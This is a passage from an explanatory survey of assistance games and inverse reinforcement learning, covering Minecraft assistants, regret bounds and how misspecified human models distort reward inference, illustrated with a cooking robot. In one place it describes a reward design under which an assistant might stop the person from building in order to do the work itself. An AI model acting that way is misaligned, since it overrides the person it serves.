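92(1 − θ) ≤ 51, which means θ ≥ 41/92

The same comparison with paperclips gives 92θ ≤ 51, or θ ≤ 51/92. The person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The robot's responses are still best when the person behaves this way, so neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

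Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that in some assistance games, a person whose robot expects expert behaviour does better by behaving differently. The average gain in this example is small. If all values of θ are equally likely, θ falls in this range only about 11% of the time, and teaching raises the average total from 69 to just under 69.3. But even a small gain gives the person a reason to break the robot's assumption, so designers should expect experienced users to do it.

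### Teaching on a grid

In a larger test, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The reward for each square depended on how close it was to certain known points, and the robot used maximum entropy IRL to infer how much each point mattered.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two versions of the person. The expert simply maximised reward. The teacher chose the path that maximised

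φ(path) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(path)‖²

The first term is the reward from the path. The second is a penalty that grows as the path's feature totals move away from φ_θ, the average totals the robot would expect from someone with the true weights θ. The number η sets the size of the penalty.

In one example, the expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that square was. The teacher visited both of the good areas. Across 500 random reward settings, with either 3 or 10 features, robots that watched the teacher had lower regret and estimated the reward more accurately than robots that watched the expert.

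Regret also depended on how much error the robot expected from the teacher. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing. If it expected perfect behaviour, many different rewards led to the same path, so the teacher could not show which was right. Regret was lowest between these extremes.

### How people show a task

The teacher on the grid was a program designed around how the robot learns, which a cook wouldn't know. In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested what people do. In one experiment, 60 online participants moved through a small grid to one of three goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

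People who were showing the task chose routes that pointed clearly to one goal more often than people who were just doing it, even though arriving at the goal was enough to reveal its location. Over three trials, the first group took such a route 1.82 times on average, and the second group 1.05 times.

Another 60 participants crossed a grid with tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those demonstrating it crossed several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and walked back and forth between safe colours. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those just doing the task, yet the two groups' winnings didn't differ measurably.

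Ho and colleagues gave both sets of recordings to a standard IRL program, which treated everyone as just doing the task. It learned the true rewards better from the people who were showing how to do the task. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain that pauses, repetition and exaggeration have special meaning when both the person and the observer understand that the action is a demonstration. A cook who doesn't know that the robot is learning has no reason to provide this richer evidence.

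Milli and Dragan (2019) argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that it is riskier for a robot to assume that people are teaching it than to assume that they are just going about their business. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees someone take the pavement, which is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a person who is just walking uses each half the time, but a person who is teaching always takes the grass. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes the person is just walking will put the odds at 2 to 1 that the grass is forbidden, while a robot that assumes the person is teaching will be certain that it is.

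Their proof compares four pairings of person and robot, and needs only three steps:

1. With a person who teaches, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as one that doesn't.
2. With a robot that doesn't expect teaching, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't, because the teaching is designed for that robot.
3. With a person who doesn't teach, a robot that doesn't expect teaching does at least as well as one that does.

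Steps 2 and 3 imply that overlooking real teaching is never worse than seeing teaching where there is none. Milli and Dragan confirmed this with the recordings from the coloured-tile experiment. The robot that didn't expect teaching did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. They found evidence that this was because people vary in how much they teach, but having the robot estimate how much each person teaches didn't help.

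### Asking and waiting

In 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues argued against separating learning from acting. A system that learns a reward function before it acts needs one policy for learning and another for acting. In an assistance game, a single policy does both, so the robot can choose its questions based on what it is about to do.

Suppose the cook wants either onion soup or an onion tart and won't be home until six. A robot that has finished its learning phase picks the more likely dish and makes it. A robot with a single policy for learning and acting can soften the onions, which both dishes need, and ask which one to make when the cook gets home. If there is no flour, the robot can't make the tart, so it doesn't need to ask.

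Whether the robot should wait depends on the stakes and on how sure it is. Suppose the right dinner is worth 10, the wrong one is worth nothing, and waiting to find out which is right lowers the value by 1. If the robot considers soup and tart equally likely, guessing is worth 5 on average and waiting is worth 9. If it is 95% sure of soup, guessing is worth 9.5, so it should start on the soup.

A robot that can learn and act at the same time could still choose to learn first and act later, so its best policy can't do worse than the best policy with two separate phases. But a training program may not find either one.

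*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an extreme case in which the robot learns nothing about the reward until a certain time and then learns it exactly. Until then, the robot benefits from reaching situations from which it could do well whatever the reward turns out to be. For example, it could soften the onions but hold off on finishing a tart, which would rule out the other dinner.

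A robot that acts can also learn by changing the person's surroundings. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a maze in which a person heads for a target and a robot can unlock doors but doesn't know where the target is. Each choice of doors creates a different maze, and the person's route through it gives the robot new evidence. In experiments with random environments and mazes, the learner estimated the reward much better than in the standard IRL setting, where the surroundings never change. Unlike the learners in the previous section that chose their environments but could only collect demonstrations, this robot is also trying to help the person each time it chooses doors.

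### Building houses in Minecraft

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only in toy worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) set up a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a version of the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, on a site of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. The pair gains one point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses one for each block wrongly placed or removed.

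Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning method. Most of the assistant's early attempts at building were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. One fix they tried was to reward the assistant only for blocks it placed, but they warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might then stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

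AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. It also estimates which actions are promising and how much reward is still to come. A search program, adapted from the one AlphaZero used to master chess and Go, uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before choosing one.

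In tests on new houses, a simulated builder working alone took about 200 building actions and completed 71% of the house. With an AssistanceZero assistant, the builder took 158 actions and the pair completed 80%. The assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best PPO assistant.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants by imitation. One learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated sessions without seeing the blueprints, much as a code-completion tool predicts what a programmer will type. The other was a copy of the first with further training on recordings of an expert human assistant. They tested all three assistants with a more capable simulated builder:

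| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to copy a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In one study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the assistant that copied a human, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the copying assistant scored 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, such as when someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks and it removed the others itself.

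This is the best evidence so far that a machine can help real people while still learning what they want. It is weaker evidence against imitation, because AssistanceZero practised at length with simulated builders on houses whose designs were available to its training program, while the imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions with a human assistant. The study also didn't include an assistant that first inferred a reward function by watching and then acted on it, so it doesn't test whether learning and acting at the same time works better than learning first.

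Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. The messages would be the actions, one language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant trained like this would have a reason to ask clarifying questions.

### Computation and guarantees

Computing the best pair of policies exactly is impractical in most realistic cases, because the planner has to choose an action for every wish the person might have and a response to every action the person might take. With ten possible wishes, and five possible actions each for the person and the AI system, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies for a single exchange.

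In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, published the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee for learning to play such games over many rounds. In each round, the person has a wish, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The robot sees the action but not the wish, and responds. Both then see the reward. The guarantee concerns a quantity they call assistance regret:

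(1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

The factor 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. Over T rounds, this regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the regret per round shrinks towards zero and the pair eventually earns, on average, at least about 63% of what the best pair would. This decline is slow, because halving the bound on regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the robot agree on a code beforehand, the regret grows more slowly, roughly as √T, and halving the bound per round takes about four times as many rounds.

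The algorithms avoid checking every pair by exploiting diminishing returns. Teaching the robot a response to a particular action is worth less if the robot and its partner already have other good ways to cooperate. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee this kind of progress towards more than 63% unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised programs can solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists consider too hard for them.

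The guarantee requires the person to also follow an algorithm that seldom changes how they signal their wishes. A cook would also have to let the robot know how good every dinner was. The proof assumes that nothing the robot does affects the person's later wishes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when later wishes can depend on earlier rounds.

### Relying on a model of the person

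Assistance games still need a model of the person. The robot uses it to interpret what the person does, as in IRL, and to predict how the person will react to the robot's next action.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models of a Minecraft builder, using 18 recorded sessions with five people. After ten minutes, real people had completed 80% of a house. Models trained purely to earn reward had completed 99% or more but predicted people's individual actions badly. Behaviour clones predicted actions well but had completed at most 41%, apparently because small errors built up. The best assistants had practised with models that combined cloning with planning, and the combined model used for the study with people completed 75%. The most successful assistance game so far therefore depended partly on copying people.

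The basic game also assumes that the person knows what they want, but a cook may still be finding out whether they like anchovies. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the robot increase the person's ability to control their surroundings instead of inferring their goal. Such a robot might clear the worktop whatever the cook is planning, but it wouldn't know whether to make soup or a tart.

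The theory describes how an ideal assistant behaves, but training a large neural network to score well in an assistance game doesn't ensure that the network works like one. It might track its uncertainty, or it might have learned behavior that looks the same on the training tasks but fails elsewhere.

### Acting while still ignorant

A robot that acts while it is learning will sometimes act on a wrong guess. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which the person can't prevent this. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

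The person wants A and places a block at the side. A robot that uses ordinary IRL assumes that the person is acting as if alone. Someone who wanted B would also start at the side half the time, so the block is only weak evidence for A. If the robot's initial probability for A was b, then even if it assumes that the person never makes mistakes, the probability rises only to

2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.3, that is 0.46. The robot still assigns B the higher probability and puts its block on top, which completes B. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side, which also completes B. Whenever the robot initially assigns B a probability above two-thirds, the person cannot get A.

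Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes the person is taking its reaction into account. Someone who wanted B would start on top, because only B needs a block there, so a block at the side must mean A. They prove that in games where such signals don't reduce the reward, one round of this reasoning finds a best pair of policies, which a program can compute quickly.

The proof assumes a person who reasons perfectly. If someone who wants B starts at the side without thinking about the robot, they will get A, which is the kind of mistake Milli and Dragan warn about. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot at least responds more to what the person does, whether or not its model is accurate. (Whether uncertainty about the goal also makes a robot accept being switched off is a separate question.)

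Building the wrong wall in Minecraft wastes a few seconds' work, but a robot that cooks on its first evening in a kitchen could start a fire before it has learned anything about the cook. The assistance game allows for this, since a robot that takes into account how bad fires are and how little information it has will begin with the washing-up. This requires the robot to have the information that fires are bad before it starts.

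One compromise is to watch first and then keep learning while helping. Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (2021), using a small grid world where simulated agents walked to one of four goals, sometimes around a wall. A helper could open a shortcut through the wall for a small penalty. Before deciding whether to open it, the helper saw the agent's first four steps on each of four earlier trips.

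A helper that did not see those trips scored −4.82 on average, and the best possible score was −4.47. A helper that saw the trips and had first practised predicting the agents' actions scored −4.59, which closes about two thirds of the gap. Practising on trips labelled with the agents' true goals gave the same score. But the helper learned when to open the wall from a reward it received each time an agent reached its goal. A household robot would need a comparable sign that it had helped.

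## How wrong a model of the person can be before the inference fails

A robot that infers goals needs a model of the person, whether it watches first or learns while it helps. Designers can improve this model, but they will never perfect it. People overvalue rewards that come soon, overestimate their control over chance, and repeat the same mistakes.

If a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward, every improvement to the model helps, and designers can stop when it is good enough. If a small error can cause a large one, a robot that predicts the cook almost perfectly could still be badly wrong about what the cook wants. (Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result is about a robot that doesn't know how the cook plans at all. Here the robot has a model that is nearly right.)

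Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a theorem supporting each answer. In both theorems, the reward depends on unknown numbers θ. The person's real behaviour is π\*, but the robot assumes it is π̃ and estimates θ as θ̃, the value that makes the recordings most probable under that assumption. The error in the model is the KL divergence between π\* and π̃, which is zero if they match.

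### A tiny error with a huge effect

The pessimistic theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the amount of salt in a soup. For any recordings, any assumed model and any ε > 0, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than ε in every situation, and yet

‖θ̃ − θ\*‖ ≥ ½ × the largest possible distance between two values of θ

If θ is a single number between 0 and 10, the robot can be wrong by 5 or more. (Hong and colleagues print the inequality with squared distances, which can't be right in general. If the robot infers 5, no true value is more than 5 away.)

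The proof constructs a very strange person. Suppose the recording shows the cook adding 4.127 grams of salt, and the robot infers that the cook likes salty soup. Now imagine a cook who behaves exactly as the model predicts, except that if they hate salt, they are far more likely than predicted to add an amount in a tiny range around 4.127 grams. The range is so narrow that this hardly changes the cook's overall behaviour, but the recorded amount falls inside it, so for this cook the recording is strong evidence of hating salt.

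The construction requires a bias aimed at exactly the actions that a camera happened to record, which nobody has. Hong and colleagues call it adversarial and consider it unlikely to occur in practice. It still rules out a guarantee based only on how closely the model matches the person's behaviour.

### When the damage stays in proportion

The optimistic theorem adds an assumption about how behaviour depends on the reward, and concludes that

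average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between π\* and π̃

The average on the right covers only the situations the person enters, with their true reward, so halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

The added assumption is strong log-concavity. For any action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against θ, must curve downward everywhere by at least c, so it can never fall and then rise again. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla and will never switch to vanilla because chocolate becomes more rewarding. They also found a simple case where the assumption fails, a grid of nine squares in which going up is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is in between.

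Suppose stirring the onions is worth θ more to the cook than leaving them, and the true θ is 1. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that the cook will stir 73% of the time. The real cook is slightly distracted and stirs 70% of the time, so the robot infers a θ of 0.85. The divergence is only 0.0024. If the designers know that θ lies between −2 and 2, c is about 0.09, and the theorem limits the error to about 0.23, compared with an actual error of 0.15.

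If θ could lie anywhere between −5 and 5, the limit would rise to about 0.9. Someone with a very strong preference nearly always does the same thing, so an even stronger preference would hardly change their behaviour, and c is small. The guarantee is therefore weakest when designers have to allow for strong preferences.

Hong and colleagues also worked out what the theorem implies for particular biases. If the person discounts the future by γ\* and the robot assumes γ̃, then

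KL divergence ≤ 2 |A| R_max × |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. A similar formula covers people with false beliefs about how the world responds to their actions. Both limits shrink to zero with the bias, but they are loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the formula allows a divergence of 3.6, about 1,500 times that of the distracted cook.

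### Tests with biased players

Hong and colleagues then examined the errors in practice. In three grid worlds of 8 by 4 squares, a simulated person could walk to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and had to avoid lava. On 30% of moves, the person went in a direction they hadn't chosen. The robot had to infer the goal's value, given that it was between 1 and 4.

Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, so they took dangerous routes to the goal. Others were too impatient and settled for the waypoint. The robot's model included neither bias. In both cases, small differences between real and assumed behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value.

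The next test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer the position of the pad from 10,000 recorded moments of play. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the spacecraft sideways, and others had not finished training. Again, the error in the inferred reward stayed small when the error in the model of the pilot was small.

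Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls. These players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a behaviour clone on the recordings and treated it as the true person. They then gave the robot models ranging from a near-perfect pilot to the clone itself, with mixtures of the two in between. The more of the clone a model contained, the more accurately the robot located the pad.

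These results are encouraging, but the robot had only one unknown number to infer in each test. The improvement with human data was also easier to achieve than it would be in practice, because each new model moved straight towards the true behaviour. Psychologists may correct one bias in a model but leave another that the first had partly cancelled out.

### What the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) studied exactly how a real person can differ from a standard model before the inference fails. They assumed unlimited recordings, so any failure must come from the model.

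| The robot assumes that the person | The real person may be | What the robot still gets right |
|---|---|---|
| always chooses the best action | no different | – |
| is Boltzmann-rational | anyone who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | which policies are best |
| is Boltzmann-rational | Boltzmann-rational with another β | how all policies rank |

The assumption of perfect choice is fragile because the robot has to treat every mistake as evidence of what the person wants. If the cook leaves the onions unstirred just once, the robot has to conclude that leaving them is as good as stirring.

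The Boltzmann model tolerates much larger errors about how the person chooses, but only when the robot needs to identify the person's favourite option. Suppose the cook makes their favourite dinner on 50% of evenings, their least favourite on 30% because it is quick, and one they like moderately on 20%. The robot correctly identifies the favourite, but it also infers that the cook prefers the quick dinner to the moderately liked one, so it serves the quick dinner when the ingredients for the favourite run out.

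A wrong β does not harm the ranking, however large the error, though with only a few recordings it still distorts the robot's confidence. But Skalse and Abate proved that if the robot is wrong about the discount factor or the person's beliefs about how the world works, it can't be sure of learning even which policies are best. In 2023 they presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct ranking.

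A year later, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that there is no such guarantee. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the two functions rank all policies the same way, at 1 they rank them in opposite ways, and at about 0.5 they are essentially unrelated. Any error in the robot's discount factor, or in its model of how the world responds to actions, can make the inferred reward about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be.

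Suppose a cook can serve dinner now, for a reward of 0, or make a stock first, for a reward of −899 now and 1,000 one step later, when the better dinner is served. With a discount factor of 0.90, making the stock is worth −899 + 900 = 1. With a factor of 0.89, it is worth −899 + 890 = −9, so the cook serves dinner now. A robot that sees this and assumes the cook's factor is 0.90 will wrongly conclude that even someone with that factor should not make the stock.

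Skalse and Abate also proved that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a good inference when the observed behaviour differs slightly from what the model predicts. A cook who prefers soft onions by 0.001 and one who prefers burnt onions by 0.001 want opposite things, but at β = 1 the first stirs 50.03% of the time and the second 49.98%. A tiny error in the model could make the robot confuse them. Excluding reward functions with small numbers doesn't solve this, because large rewards can cancel out, as the chore and the better dinner nearly do.

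### Why the verdicts differ

The two sets of theorems are compatible, and they differ partly in what counts as a large error. For the two nearly indifferent cooks, the inferred θ is wrong by only 0.002, which Hong and colleagues count as tiny. On Skalse and Abate's scale, the same error is the largest possible. They object that the distance between parameters doesn't show whether it is safe to act on the inferred reward. Doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot but not what the robot should do. If a very weak preference is reversed, the parameters hardly change, yet the robot should make the opposite choice.

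If a cook barely cares about onions, confusing the two makes almost no difference to each dinner, so Hong and colleagues' measure seems more sensible. In the stock example, if the rewards were a thousand times smaller, the cook would also be nearly indifferent, but only because a large drawback and a large benefit happen to balance. They would no longer balance in a kitchen with ready-made stock, and a robot that had misjudged them could do much worse there.

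The theorems also differ in which rewards they cover. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee for every possible reward function, so a single bad pair defeats it. Hong and colleagues assume that a correct model would single out one reward function, which they admit is a strong assumption. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption fails in most real cases. Many of their bad pairs come from potential shaping, the kind of ambiguity that Hong and colleagues exclude.

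How wrong the model can be therefore depends in practice on how many reward functions the designers allow. A robot that has to infer one number, such as the position of a landing pad, can probably do so with a roughly correct model. A neural network with millions of adjustable numbers can represent many rewards that cancel out in one place and not in another, though nobody has proved that training would select one of these. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the reward functions could remove the bad pairs, but only if the true reward is still allowed.

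### Impatience and false beliefs

The standard model of impatience is wrong for most people. Rohin Shah gave an example in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Today, Shah might prefer two chocolates in 31 days to one in 30 days, but 30 days from now, Shah might rather have one chocolate immediately than wait a day for two.

No constant discount factor γ can explain why a person would choose two chocolates in 31 days over one in 30 days, but take the one when day 30 arrives. Today, the one chocolate is worth γ³⁰ and the two are worth 2γ³¹, so the person should prefer two whenever γ is above 0.5. On day 30, the values are 1 and 2γ, which gives the same answer. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + kt, explains the switch. With k = 2, the one chocolate is worth 0.016 today and the two are worth 0.032, but on day 30 the values are 1 and 0.67.

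A robot that assumes a constant γ will treat one of the two choices as a mistake, or as a sign that the person's tastes have changed. Skalse and Abate cite Evans and colleagues, who in 2016 built an approximation of hyperbolic discounting into IRL. Their method helps only if the designers anticipated the bias.

False beliefs lead to a similar error. Suppose the cook thinks the oven runs cooler than it does, sets it too high, and burns the bread every week. A robot that assumes the cook understands the oven will infer that the cook likes burnt bread. In this kitchen, it will burn the bread, as would a robot that only copied the cook's actions. With a new oven, the copying robot would use the old setting, which might turn out fine, but the robot that inferred a taste for burnt bread would adjust the setting to make sure the bread burned.

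Hong and colleagues give the practical example of people operating a robot arm with unfamiliar controls, where the robot infers the wrong goal from their clumsy movements. Reddy and colleagues found that the inferred reward is more accurate when the system also infers what the person believes about the controls. Viano and colleagues instead designed an IRL algorithm that tolerates some error about how the world works.

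### Options the person didn't know about

Jeon and colleagues warned that a robot can misread a person's choice if it is wrong about what else the person could have chosen. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues later studied this kind of error and found that it can be catastrophic.

Suppose the cook uses margarine every evening because they don't know that there is butter at the back of the freezer. The robot knows about the butter and assumes the cook does too. It considers two hypotheses, that the cook prefers butter by 1 or margarine by 1, and assumes that β = 1. Each evening multiplies the robot's odds in favour of margarine by 2.7, so after ten evenings they are about 22,000 to 1. More watching makes the robot more certain, but the correct odds stay even, because the cook knows of only one option and using it reveals nothing about which they prefer.

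The opposite error, leaving out an option the cook considered, is milder. If the robot didn't know the cook was considering olive oil, its conclusion about butter and margarine still holds, because under the Boltzmann formula the relative probability of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. The robot only misses what the choice revealed about olive oil. Designers who are unsure what the cook knew about should therefore prefer a list that is too short to one that is too long, provided it includes whatever the cook chose.

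### People who are still learning

A cook who has just moved to a new country may try an unfamiliar dish several times before deciding they dislike it. A robot that doesn't account for the cook still learning their own tastes will treat each attempt as evidence that they like the dish.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek and colleagues, May 2026) analyses what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. The observer sees what the person does but not how much they enjoy the result. In one version, the person is a no-regret learner, meaning the average amount they lose by not always making the best choice shrinks to zero over time.

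Watching such a person is enough to find out what is best for them. The observer can assume that the cook's favourite dinner is whatever they made last, which amounts to copying the cook one day late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following this guess is at most 1 more than the cook's own loss from learning.

As with a cook who never makes mistakes, the observer may never learn the rest of the preferences. A no-regret learner who makes soup every evening may love soup and hate everything else, or may like all dinners equally, so the robot can't tell what to make when there are no vegetables for soup. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, whatever method the observer uses, there are learners for whom the observer's error about the full reward never shrinks.

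A less decisive person reveals more. Suppose the cook's judgement gradually becomes accurate, but they still choose with Boltzmann randomness. The observer can then work backwards from how often the cook makes each dinner:

estimated reward of a = (1/β) × (log p(a) − average of log p over all options)

where p(a) is the share of evenings on which the cook made a. If β = 1 and the cook made soup on 60% of evenings, a tart on 30% and salad on 10%, the estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks towards zero as long as the cook keeps learning fast enough. The guarantee starts only once the cook has made every dinner at least once, and it is weak for dinners they rarely make. The observer also has to know β.

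In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured what happens when a robot ignores the fact that the person is still learning. Their simulated person repeatedly chose among four slot machines, each with a fixed but unknown probability of paying 1 rather than nothing. In a passive test, a program watched five choices without seeing the payouts and then estimated the probabilities. In each of the 50 rounds of a second test, the person proposed a machine, and a robot could play a different one. Only the person saw the result.

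The study tested five ways a person might learn which machine was best. For each, it compared a program that had the correct model of how the person learned with one that assumed the person already knew the best machine and occasionally chose another by mistake. The inference scores are logarithms of the probability density each program gave to the true payouts. A program that had not watched the person would score 0.

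| How the person learns | Inference, correct model | Inference, learning ignored | Points gained from help, correct model | Points gained from help, learning ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually plays the best machine so far | 0.49 | −0.23 | 2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | 0.95 | 0.13 | 3.75 | −1.97 |
| Plays each machine as often as it seems likely to be best (Thompson sampling) | 0.02 | −0.23 | 0.60 | −0.19 |
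| Favours machines it is unsure about, with some noise | 0.03 | −0.30 | 2.43 | 1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy (Gittins index) | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the program ignored the fact that the person was learning, observation made its estimate worse for three of the five learners. For four of the five, help from a robot that ignored learning was worse than no help.

The harm can also be permanent. Chan and colleagues prove that if a robot always plays the slot machine the person has proposed most often, and the person always proposes the one that has done best so far, the two can get stuck on a bad machine forever. Similarly, a cook whose first tart went wrong would ask for soup, the robot would keep making soup, and the cook would never find out that they like tarts. A better robot, unlike one that only watches, first makes everything so that the cook can form an opinion,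 then watches what the cook asks for.

Using a wrong model of learning was usually better than ignoring learning, but it wasn't always good enough. For example, the learner that usually played the best machine so far did worse with help from every robot trained for a different kind of learner. All of these learners were simple programs, and people may learn differently from any of them.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found similar harm in a passive setting where people also have to learn how the world works. Their robot watched a simulated learner in a grid of 25 squares and had to pick the true reward function from 25 candidates, each starting at a probability of 4%. When the robot ignored learning, the true reward function's probability was barely above 4% after 181 recordings. When it modelled learning but got one setting of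 the learning method moderately wrong, that probability often reached 20% or more.

The first recordings misled the robot most, because the learner's behaviour only later came to match the robot's model. Giles and Chan think this justifies the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record them. A household robot could similarly ignore what it observed in the first weeks after the cook moved in.

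But those early weeks can contain information available at no other time. Giles and Chan describe someone with two actions, each of which produces an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows these odds has no reason to prefer either action, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. Someone still learning the odds who gets an apple and repeats the action probably likes apples. In another test, four reward functions related by potential shaping produced identical behaviour in people who had finished learning, but the robot could tell them apart by watching how a learner's behaviour changed. To do so, it needed an accurate model of how the person learned.

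### Learning the biases from data

If designers can't list every bias, a robot could try to learn them. Rohin Shah and three colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They used a neural network to represent how a simulated person plans, including any biases, and inferred the person's reward at the same time.

Training the model of the person and the reward together to match the person's behaviour didn't work. Shah told Filan that the result predicted the behaviour, but that a system pursuing the inferred reward earned about zero on average, as it would have with a random reward. Armstrong and Mindermann had described this problem.

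Shah and colleagues therefore tried two versions, each with an additional assumption. In the first, they gave the program the true rewards for half of the tasks. It learned the person's biases from those tasks, then kept its model of the planner fixed while it inferred the rewards for the rest. In the second, they trained the network to plan perfectly, then let it adjust to the person's behaviour. The second version assumes that people are close to rational. Both also assume that people plan in the same way in every task.

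Learning the planner could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But to make the planner learnable, the researchers had to replace an exact planning program with a neural network that only approximated one, and this harmed the inferences far more than learning the biases helped them. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need both data and known facts about human biases. Better networks could reduce the loss from approximate planning, but the method would still need one of the two assumptions.

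Knowing someone's true rewards for half of all tasks is a demanding requirement, though experimenters can meet it in some cases. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they should be worth twice as much as one, however the person values money. A robot could learn a cook's biases from games that pay in tickets, but it would have to assume that the cook has the same biases in the kitchen.

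### When a bias helps the observer

A bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* gives the example of a person near a hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions beyond it. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so their behaviour reveals nothing about which reward they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one is larger.

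As Hong and colleagues summarise the results, a robot that knows what kind of irrationality to expect can infer the reward better from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. The benefit depends on that knowledge. A robot that mistook the optimist for a rational person would have to explain why they walked so close to the hole, and it might conclude that they don't mind falling in.

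## What goes wrong when the machine starts to act

Once the robot starts cooking, its own actions, rather than the cook's, determine which situations it sees. A robot that predicted the cook almost perfectly all month can therefore predict badly on its first evening alone, even though the cook's tastes, the stove and the ingredients haven't changed.

The case for watching first depends on whether what the robot learned still holds once it starts to act. A robot that copies the cook can drift into situations the cook never showed it, while one that pursues an inferred reward may choose plans that lead to such situations because it overestimates how good some of them are.

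### How small errors build up

Suppose making dinner takes T steps. In the situations the cook gets into, the robot chooses a different action from the cook with probability ε at each step, and each bad step adds at most 1 to the total loss. If mistakes didn't affect later situations, the robot would make Tε of them per dinner on average. With 100 steps and ε = 0.01, that is one mistake per dinner.

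But if the robot turns the heat down too late, the onions are darker than any in the recordings. The robot then has no example to copy and will probably make another mistake. Three steps give a limit on the damage:

1. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, if the error rate is the same at every step.
2. A first mistake at step t can spoil that step and every later one, which is T − t + 1 steps.
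3. Adding this up over all t gives ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2, which is at most T²ε.

For the same dinner, T²ε is 100, so the bound allows every step to be wrong. Even if one mistake made every later step wrong, about 37 of the 100 steps would be wrong on average.

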